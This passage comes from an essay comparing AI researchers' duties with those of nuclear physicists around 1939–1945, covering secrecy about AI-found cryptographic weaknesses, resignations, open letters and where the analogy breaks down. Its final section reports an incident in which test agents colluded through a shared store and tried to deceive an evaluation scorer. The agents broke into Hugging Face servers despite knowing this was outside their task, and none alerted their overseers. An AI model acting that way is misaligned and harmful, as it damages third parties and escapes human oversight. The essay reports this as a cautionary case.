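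That second secret began to leak before publication. One of the people briefed wanted to be able to prove later that he had known, so he posted a hash of the paper's title, a string of characters that anyone can compute from the title but that should not reveal it. Somebody then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, was amused by this but could not see why Anthropic had not released the paper once rumours started, since the attack was no imminent threat. He had heard the rumours himself, and when readers of his blog asked about them, he refused to lie. Hundreds of people on social media attacked him for it.

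The third set is still secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by the first half of 2027.

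To apply Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to this, it helps to separate the pieces of information.

| Information | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | Have the companies disclosed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses exist | A reason to replace old cryptography sooner | A reason to search | Yes |
| Which algorithms have them | Shows what to replace first | Narrows the search | No |
| How to exploit them | Little for most; a lot for designers of new algorithms | Very large | No |

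A company that runs a website can switch to a different algorithm without knowing how an attack works, but an attacker needs to know. Publishing the warning and withholding the method is therefore sensible, at least for a while. Frisch and Peierls did not have this option, since a public warning about a uranium bomb would have told Germany nearly everything. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend, because replacing cryptography across a large organisation takes years, and someone who doesn't know which parts are weakest may begin with the wrong ones.

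### Withholding results or stopping the research?

The American government has asked AI companies to pause some research, which goes further than asking them to withhold results. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause apparently began in October. VandeHei confirms the request but says it is unclear whether all three companies complied. The NSA is also weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

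The secrecy of 1940 is a precedent for withholding results, but not for stopping research. Breit's committee kept papers out of the journals but passed them to other researchers, who carried on with the work. If the Americans had stopped studying reactors to keep Germany from learning about them, they would have lost their lead. Anthropic and OpenAI make much the same point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

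A pause has some merit, because a spy can't steal an attack that nobody has found. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, estimates that halting the three companies' work gains only between a few months and a year or two. He warns that defenders won't find out in advance what will break, and that general AI models will keep improving, so whoever resumes the search, in America or elsewhere, may break several things in quick succession. He would accept these drawbacks if the consequences of continuing were bad enough. A pause doesn't seem worthwhile here, since defenders also learn from the research which systems to replace, and the companies can keep their findings secret without stopping the work.

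### How many months does withholding buy?

The time by which open-weight models lag behind the best closed models gives a rough estimate of how long an AI company can keep a discovery to itself. Once a model as capable as the one that made the discovery is available to download, anyone with enough computing power can try to repeat it without needing a company's permission.

Estimates of the lag vary with what people measure. Raschka's estimate of 93 days comes from general benchmark scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is closer to the subject of this section. For cryptography, Mowshowitz guesses that Chinese models would take about 12 months to make the discoveries that American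 companies had put off. The table counts each lag from the joint statement.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | Secret lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks | 93 days | 8 March 2027 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mid-April 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | June or early July 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Cryptography | About 12 months | December 2027 |

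These dates could be too late, because the companies made their discoveries some time before 5 December and the delay should be counted from then. They could also be too early, because the companies used unreleased models, while the first three estimates compare open models with ones that customers could already use. Somebody also has to look in the right place, which the announcement has made more likely. A foreign government with its own secret models, or with stolen weights, would not have to wait for an open one. Actual reconstructions have been quick, taking two months for Google's circuits and six for GPT-2.

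Withholding probably keeps a result secret for between three months and a year. If Epoch AI's figure is right and the two companies keep to their timetable, they will have replaced their own cryptography at about the time the secret gets out, but many banks, hospitals and governments will not have. For messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, withholding only delays when a stranger can read them, because replacing an algorithm in 2027 can't protect what people sent in 2026.

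A delay of a few months is still worthwhile if people use it to make repairs. In 1940 a delay could help the Allies only if they got ahead in the meantime, and the war gave them a strong reason to do so. Withholding a result without a plan for using the time only postpones the harm. The companies at least announced a deadline for themselves, and the government issued guidance for everyone else.

### Who checks the people who keep the secret?

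Outsiders can't judge a result that they can't see. After the government's warning, experts tried to work out what the companies had found, and the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collected their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of one internet company, who had been at a briefing, advised people to assume that both of the main kinds of web encryption were affected. Another expert had heard from a reliable source that one common elliptic curve was "broken". A programmer inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that common elliptic curves could be attacked without a quantum computer. Soviet readers of the Smyth Report had made the same kind of inference from a deleted sentence.

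VandeHei, by contrast, writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The accounts may be compatible, since cryptographers call a system broken well before anyone can read its messages. But people who have to decide how fast to replace their systems can't tell whether they are. According to Soghoian, the people who know are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. He fears a rushed, badly tested changeover that takes down important services.

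Secrecy also makes it easier to bluff. Ivezic expects sellers of dubious security products to claim that they too have broken strong encryption but can't reveal how. He suggests testing such claims by asking for a forged signature or the solution to a public challenge, which anyone who can break the system could provide without explaining the method. Anthropic and OpenAI could do this if their attacks are practical. If the attacks are only theoretical, the companies could let independent cryptographers check the mathematics in confidence. Either would be better than asking the public to trust them, though Google's faulty proof shows that the verification method also needs checking.

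The people who keep a secret also gain power from it. The NSA's job includes breaking other people's codes, so it may want to use a weakness that it asks companies to withhold. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said the government is right to decide who sees what and when. But a single agency that wants both to read messages and to protect them is not a neutral judge, even if Altman is right that no company should decide alone.

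Clearances would also shut out some of the researchers. A source in Geo News warns that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. In 1940, the British committee that took up the Frisch–Peierls memorandum similarly excluded Frisch and Peierls at first, because they came from enemy countries.

Frisch and Peierls warned about civilian deaths, but they had no control over what governments did with the memorandum after they handed it over. An AI researcher who tells only the government about a dangerous result is in the same position. She has kept the result from criminals, but she has also chosen who gets it, and she is partly responsible for that choice if she had good reason to expect the government to misuse it.

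Researchers can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance when the secrecy will end. Breit promised physicists eventual publication, but Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no date for publishing their methods. If open-weight models will be able to repeat the work within about a year, publishing it by then would give attackers little they could not find themselves. Researchers could therefore promise to publish by that date unless independent reviewers find a specific reason to wait.

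## Once the danger is known, should a researcher refuse, leave, warn or stay?

A researcher who doesn't publish a dangerous result still has to decide whether to continue the work. A few physicists refused to join the bomb project, and Joseph Rotblat left it. Others warned the government, or stayed because they hoped to influence what it did with the weapon. AI researchers have also done each of these things.

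### Refusing to take part

Lise Meitner, who had explained fission with Frisch, reportedly turned down an invitation to work on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, she said, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, but her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime puts it in 1943, which fits better because Los Alamos did not open until April 1943 and the British scientists went there at the end of that year.

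Meitner's refusal did not slow the project. Britain sent about two dozen scientists without her, including her nephew, Otto Frisch. But she never adopted the aim of building a weapon, so she does not share responsibility for it the way the Los Alamos staff do. She also gave something up by refusing, because she was isolated and poorly equipped in Stockholm and would have worked with Frisch and many old colleagues at Los Alamos.

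Isidor Rabi declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy because he didn't want three centuries of physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction, but he visited Los Alamos as an adviser and watched the first test.

AI staff have had more effect when they refused together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct for more than six years, until the company dropped its promise in February 2025. The Pentagon still got its system, though, after Palantir, a software company that works for the military, took over much of the work.

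### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat began research on a bomb in Liverpool in November 1939 because he thought only the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using one. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* describes how he agonised over this from the start. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and left before the end of the year. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

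Rotblat gave his reasons for leaving in a 1985 article, part of which the museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat published this 41 years later, but it is believable, since Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. Bohr, who expected an arms race, also talked to Rotblat about it. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home.

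The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick file that accused him of planning to parachute into Poland and give the Soviets the secret of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove parts of it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. (He had every reason to be. In March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her.)

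Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and his former colleagues tested the bomb less than seven months later. His leaving did not delay them, and since nobody knew his reasons, it couldn't persuade anyone else to leave.

Rotblat later asked why others had stayed after the German threat was gone. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb worked, and meant to join the debate about its use only after the test. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority and that most scientists on the project were content to let somebody else decide.

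Those who waited for the test made a serious mistake, because waiting left them only nine days. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and the order to use the bombs went out on 25 July. An AI researcher who waits to object until a model has shown what it can do may have the same problem if the company plans to release it soon afterwards.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was publicized, unlike Rotblat's. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to the post that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning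 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

Two people who had stayed at Anthropic made the warning much more credible. A company can't dismiss the people who run its safety research as easily as a man who has left, whom it can call disgruntled or out of date. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

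Within two weeks, Amodei had publicly called for stricter regulation and slower development, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to Digi.no's *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* ("AI is like nuclear weapons", 2026). The UN General Assembly was also due to discuss the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Break-ins by AI agents that summer had already alarmed people, so the response wasn't due to Coxon alone. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, attribute the surge in public attention partly to the executives' own statements.

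Attention also does not guarantee restraint. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and that it told journalists about the model on the day Coxon resigned. Some people also doubted the executives' motives. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that a general slowdown would let the American companies keep their lead.

### The letter to Roosevelt

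Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, was the most successful warning of the nuclear age, and it helped to start a bomb project. It explained that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovakia. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen calls the letter the nuclear age's "first great act of scientific responsibility". He argues that nobody could take the knowledge back, so Szilard and his colleagues had to inform the leaders of a democracy.

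The letter's immediate effect was small. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. But the letter made uranium a matter for the government, and the scientists behind it soon found they had little say in what the government did. In 1940 the army refused Einstein a security clearance. Late in life he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been a great mistake, though he thought the danger of a German bomb gave him some excuse.

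He was probably too hard on himself, given what anyone knew in 1939. But his letter shows the risk of warning a government that a rival may get a powerful technology first. The government learns about the technology's power as well as its danger, and may well conclude that it should have the technology too. AI researchers who tell politicians that whoever builds superintelligence will dominate the world should expect some of those politicians to try to build it.

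### The warnings of 1945

Szilard tried the same method again when he wanted to restrain his own government. In March 1945 Einstein signed another letter, asking Roosevelt to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April before they could meet. The White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, and Szilard left in despair.

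That June, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the plutonium chemist Glenn Seaborg, wrote the Franck Report. Their chairman, James Franck, had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and had come to regret it deeply. He had joined the bomb project on condition that he could tell someone at the top of the government his views on using the weapon.

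In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They argued that other countries would not trust the United States afterwards, and that it needed their trust to reach an agreement on controlling atomic weapons. Without an agreement there would be an arms race, in which the United States would be unusually vulnerable because so many of its people and factories were crowded into a few cities. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. In the preamble, they wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy but felt they had to speak because few others knew of the danger.

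Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides put him off with a false excuse, so his condition did not get him a meeting with Stimson. The government then referred the question of a demonstration to a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton. They concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. They also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems, even though they were making a recommendation on one.

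Szilard's petition to Truman did no better. Seventy people at Chicago signed the final version of 17 July, but Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bombs, and Truman never saw it.

Even so, the signatories were not isolated. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. Another 37 percent preferred a demonstration away from Japan, and 2 percent opposed any use. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nobody had defined that phrase. Some scientists may have pictured an explosion over open country, while an official could read the result as support for bombing a military target.

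Secrecy and dishonest officials contributed to the failure of these warnings, but the physicists also had a harder case to make than in 1939. The 1939 letter offered Roosevelt a weapon that he could get only with their help. In 1945 they asked Truman not to use one that he already had, during a war, when their most eminent colleagues were advising him to use it.

### Open letters about AI

Most public warnings about AI ask for less than Szilard did. In July 2026, the AI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI progress. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. One signatory compared the automation of AI research to a runaway chain reaction.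 Boaz Barak also signed, although he had inferred from the history of the bomb that a pause would make little long-term difference. These positions can be consistent, since someone can want the ability to pause without being sure that anyone should use it.

The letter's weakness is that its signatories ask nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, noticed this and wrote beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Still, the letter may have had some effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to it, while they investigated their models' break-ins. Huamani mentions only a pause in some evaluations, which would be a smaller concession.

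People outside the companies have been blunter. On 16 July 2026, 81 years to the day after the first atomic test, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). It urged the world to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*). It also called for binding rules on AI and for humans to keep all decisions about war and nuclear weapons (Bartonitschek, *Rom*). The demands are clear, but the laureates addressed them to governments, which are free to ignore them.

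### The right to warn

Rotblat was not free to explain himself, and until recently many AI employees weren't either. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice in May 2024, after journalists reported it. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

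Some legal protections for employees who warn of danger now exist. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

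The Californian law protects less than the thirteen asked for in their letter. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and it protects what they tell officials and colleagues but not public statements. It probably would not have protected Coxon, who trained models and posted on social media, if he had stayed. The European rules protect public statements in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. They are closer to that request and to what Szilard would have needed in July 1945.

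### Bohr and Oppenheimer on the inside

Niels Bohr had better access to Churchill and Roosevelt than any of the petitioners. He reached the United States in December 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark, and advised the staff at Los Alamos. He thought that Britain and America should tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, because an arms race would be harder to prevent once Stalin found that his allies had kept it from him. His arguments influenced Rotblat more than they did either leader. Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and would hardly listen. Roosevelt was friendly in August and seemed to agree, but in September the two leaders rejected the idea in writing and called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

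Oppenheimer had still more influence, and in 1945 he used it to support the bombing. Some months later he told Truman he had blood on his hands. Truman replied that he himself had made the decision.

Oppenheimer then drafted much of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the American plan of 1946. The report rejected a mere promise to outlaw atomic weapons as inadequate. It proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous activities itself and leave other research as free as possible. Oppenheimer could shape this serious proposal only because the government trusted him. The financier Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the revised plan, though Stalin might well have rejected the original too.

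In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Oppenheimer kept arguing, for example in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), which compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle. In 1954 the government withdrew his security clearance. He had influence mostly when he agreed with the people he advised, and he lost his access soon after he opposed them on something they cared about.

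### What the scientists' movement achieved

Scientists had more success once they could speak in public. After Hiroshima they formed local associations, which soon merged into the Federation of American Scientists, and in December 1945 the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* traces these groups to frustration at the failure of the Franck Report and the petition. The scientists' first big victory was over a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy. They lobbied Congress against it and helped pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up a civilian commission instead. They had also wanted to free science from secrecy, but the act imposed severe penalties for revealing atomic information.

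Rotblat became one of the movement's leaders. He switched his own research to medicine, and in 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war. Joliot also signed it, as did Percy Bridgman, who had denied that scientists have any special duty to control the uses of their discoveries. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately. These talks helped prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

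Hansen goes further in The Atlantic and credits the scientists with helping to make 1945 the only time anyone has used nuclear weapons in war. They may have helped a little, but fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, so the movement did not prevent the arms race that Franck's committee had predicted.

The historian Benjamin Wilson is more suspicious of the experts who stayed close to power. His book *Strange Stability*, summarised by Matias (2026) under the same title, describes Cold War advisers who campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. Both the public concern and the private contracts added to their standing. AI researchers who speak about extinction while helping to build the next model are open to the same suspicion, even if they are sincere.

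### How much bargaining power do AI staff have?

Common Dreams concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and agency, but they had more of both in 1939 than in 1945. In 1939 the government did not know that a bomb was possible and depended on a few physicists to tell it. By the summer of 1945 it owned the plants, the designs and two nearly finished weapons, and could have dropped both bombs even if every physicist at Chicago had resigned.

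AI staff are in a stronger position than the physicists of 1945, at least for now. Their skills are scarce, and they can change employers, talk to journalists and quit at short notice. They used this power in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in charge within five days of his dismissal.

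That example is less encouraging than it looks, because the employees wanted their chief executive back and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. A strike for slower development would require them to act against their own financial interests. Almost as many of them would also have to join, because a company can replace a dozen employees who object on principle, as Google could in 2018.

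Employees' bargaining power may also be temporary. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. A company that can do its research with AI depends less on its researchers, so it will worry much less about a threat to resign. Governments may also intervene, as the US government did with physics, and they have already asked for a say in some cryptographic research. Employees who intend to bargain for safety measures should therefore do it soon.

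### The case for staying

Many researchers at AI companies say that if careful people leave, careless people will do the work. This argument is reasonable. Events in September 2026 support it to some extent, since Hubinger and Marks could confirm what Coxon wrote only because they still worked there. Someone has to run the safety tests, and insiders may notice dangers that outsiders can't see.

Whether staying does more good than harm depends on how much influence a person has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that one engineer's work raises this by 0.01 percentage points by helping the company move faster. Suppose she also has a 1 in 100 chance of getting it to adopt a safety measure that would lower the risk by 2 points. On average, this would lower the risk by 0.02 points, more than her work adds, so she should stay. If her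 chance is 1 in 500, the average reduction is only 0.004 points, and staying does more harm than good.

Few people can tell which of these figures is closer to the truth, and someone who owns valuable shares in the company has a motive to choose the flattering one. Oppenheimer and Bohr both seem to have overestimated how much influence their access would give them.

A researcher can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, and telling colleagues who will hold her to it. Rotblat had such a condition, because he had joined only to deter a German bomb and could recognise when that reason had gone. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but found new reasons to stay. An AI researcher might decide to leave if her company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests, or drops a promise that persuaded her to join. Even this may fail under pressure.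 Rotblat wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, because people seem to throw their moral ideas overboard once a war begins.

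## Where does the comparison break down?

Critics of the fission analogy have listed dozens of differences between nuclear technology and AI, but most have no bearing on researchers' obligations. A difference matters here only if it changes what researchers can foresee, what they can do about it, or what effect their actions would have. Six differences meet this test, though they don't all favour the same side.

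| Fission | AI in late 2026 | Effect on arguments about researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs scarce uranium-235 or plutonium | Training needs scarce chips, but anyone can copy a finished model | Strengthens the duty to take care before releasing weights |
| Published results were harmless without a huge industry | Downloaded weights work at once | Weakens the excuse that harm is still many steps away |
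| Nuclear explosives have one overriding use, as weapons | The same model serves doctors, businesses and criminals | Weakens the case for refusing the work |
| Governments ran the wartime projects | Companies lead, though the US government now restricts some releases | Weakens the excuse that an elected government decides |
| The Allies feared a common enemy | Companies mostly fear competitors | Weakens the argument for building first |
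| Hiroshima proved the danger | Experts still dispute it | Leaves the duty to take precautions as it was |

### Uranium, chips and copies

*AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Klyman and Piliero (2024) do find one useful similarity. Training an advanced model requires large numbers of specialised chips, just as making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. They estimated that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power.

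The comparison breaks down once a model exists. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission needs with how easily a model spreads once its weights are released. Each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but copying a model costs almost nothing. Inspectors would also find hidden chips harder to detect than hidden uranium because chips aren't radioactive, a point Hatz reports from a 2024 study by Girish Sastry and colleagues.

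The physicists of 1939 were therefore protected by an obstacle they hadn't created. Even a reader who understood all their papers still needed a plant like Oak Ridge to build a bomb, and governments could later guard the uranium. The need for chips similarly limits who can train a model, but it limits who can run a trained one much less, because running a model takes far less computing power. Safety training doesn't make up for this, because users can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as Klyman and Piliero point out. This makes it more important to look for dangers before publishing weights.

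The scarcity of chips also makes leading AI companies harder to replace. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so if one of them declined to do so, it would make more difference than if one laboratory declined in a crowded field.

Not all dangerous nuclear material is scarce, however. In a chapter of the book edited by Rappert and Selgelid, the philosopher Nicholas Evans describes how David Hahn, an American teenager, extracted americium from smoke detectors and thorium from camping lantern mantles, and tried to build a reactor in his mother's potting shed. Hahn failed, but the authorities had to clean up the site as hazardous waste. Evans thinks everyday radioactive substances are a better comparison for most biological research than bomb material is.

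Much AI misuse, such as fraud and deepfakes, is closer to David Hahn's attempt to build a reactor in a shed than to the bombing of Hiroshima, because many people can try it with ordinary equipment and each attempt does limited damage. A researcher whose work makes fraud easier can learn little from the Manhattan Project about how careful she should be.

### One model for doctors and poisoners

Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told the science blog The Last Word on Nothing that "there is no civilian use for nuclear explosives". Governments could therefore classify research on them without depriving anyone of a useful product. The historian Alex Wellerstein, also quoted by the blog, concluded that the bomb had been the easy case. He expected that within about four decades university laboratories everywhere would be able to make customised flu viruses, using methods that medicine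 also needs.

Klyman and Piliero point out that a nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. (They go too far in saying that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France recycles it as reactor fuel.) AI has no such dividing line between peaceful and harmful uses, because a system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

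Physicists in 1939 couldn't separate peaceful research from military research either. Joliot hoped fission would provide power, while Szilard, who was studying the same reaction, feared it would lead to bombs. An AI researcher is in much the same position as Joliot on this point, and differs only from the designers at Los Alamos, who were making something with a single use.

An AI researcher who refuses to work on general models might deprive people of a medicine, whereas Rotblat deprived nobody of one by leaving Los Alamos. This weakens the case for refusing, unless the researcher's system is mainly useful for causing harm. It doesn't weaken the case for precautions, because if doctors and poisoners use the same model, someone has to tell them apart, and the company running it is usually in the best position to try.

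### Who decides, and against whom?

In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to figures that Klyman and Piliero cite. In War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of a few companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison is useful for showing how dangerous it is to give individuals so much power. But a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas she expects AI to do its harm later, when people use released models maliciously. She also quotes two experts who argue in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

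Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with presidents, not with physicists. At Los Alamos, scientists built the bomb and the president decided on its use, so the scientists could say that an elected leader had made the decision. An AI company both builds the technology and decides how to use it. Its engineers can't say that an elected leader made the decision, and they work for the person who makes it, so they have more reason to ask how that person decides.

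The American government's checks on unreleased models have narrowed this gap in 2026. An engineer whose company releases a model with the government's approval now has an excuse closer to the one the Los Alamos staff had. But it holds only if the officials knew what she knew. If her company withheld a warning sign from them, their approval does little to excuse her.

The rivalry is different too. Frisch and Peierls feared that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb, while an AI company mostly fears losing customers and investors, which is a much weaker reason to build something dangerous. Some Americans compare China to wartime Germany, but to justify the comparison they would have to show not only that China is trying to take the lead in AI, but also that a Chinese lead would be comparably terrible.

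Being more careful than a rival may not be enough. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A company that justifies its work by its safety research should ask whether that research also makes it hurry.

Commercial rivalry also changes whether secrecy or disclosure is harder. Physicists in 1939 normally published their results, so they gave something up by keeping quiet. AI companies already hide their best methods from competitors, and they find it harder to publish evidence that their own systems are dangerous. Szilard's example offers little help to an employee who has such evidence, because Szilard was asking people to say less.

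### Before there is proof

Klyman and Piliero write that governments created nuclear controls in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that controls on AI won't require a similar catastrophe. Several of the scholars Hatz reviews also note that people disagree about AI's risks in a way that they no longer could about atomic bombs after August 1945. This disagreement is a serious obstacle to negotiating a treaty.

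Disagreement about the danger matters much less to the duties of researchers. In 1939, Szilard, Fermi and Joliot had no Hiroshima to point to, and Szilard thought that this was exactly when precautions could help. An AI researcher who waits for proof of that kind will act only after people have died. The disagreement does make it harder to call her reckless if she has looked at the evidence and honestly thinks the danger is small, but it does not excuse her if she has not looked.

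### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fission analogy usually assumes that a person will misuse the research. In July 2026, AI agents caused serious harm without being told to. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited.

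OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, without access to the internet. But the agents could install software from a shared store called Artifactory, and some discovered they could leave messages there for each other. The best account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

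On 8 July an agent stuck on its task asked for help. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task without doing the hacking. They could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how each flag was found. But they had read about the test online and expected it to check, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

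That search led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, apparently for clues about how the scorer worked. They used passwords left exposed on the internet and at least two previously unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI realized where it had come from, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

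The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the explanation of one that went ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it". Another agent stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, but resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

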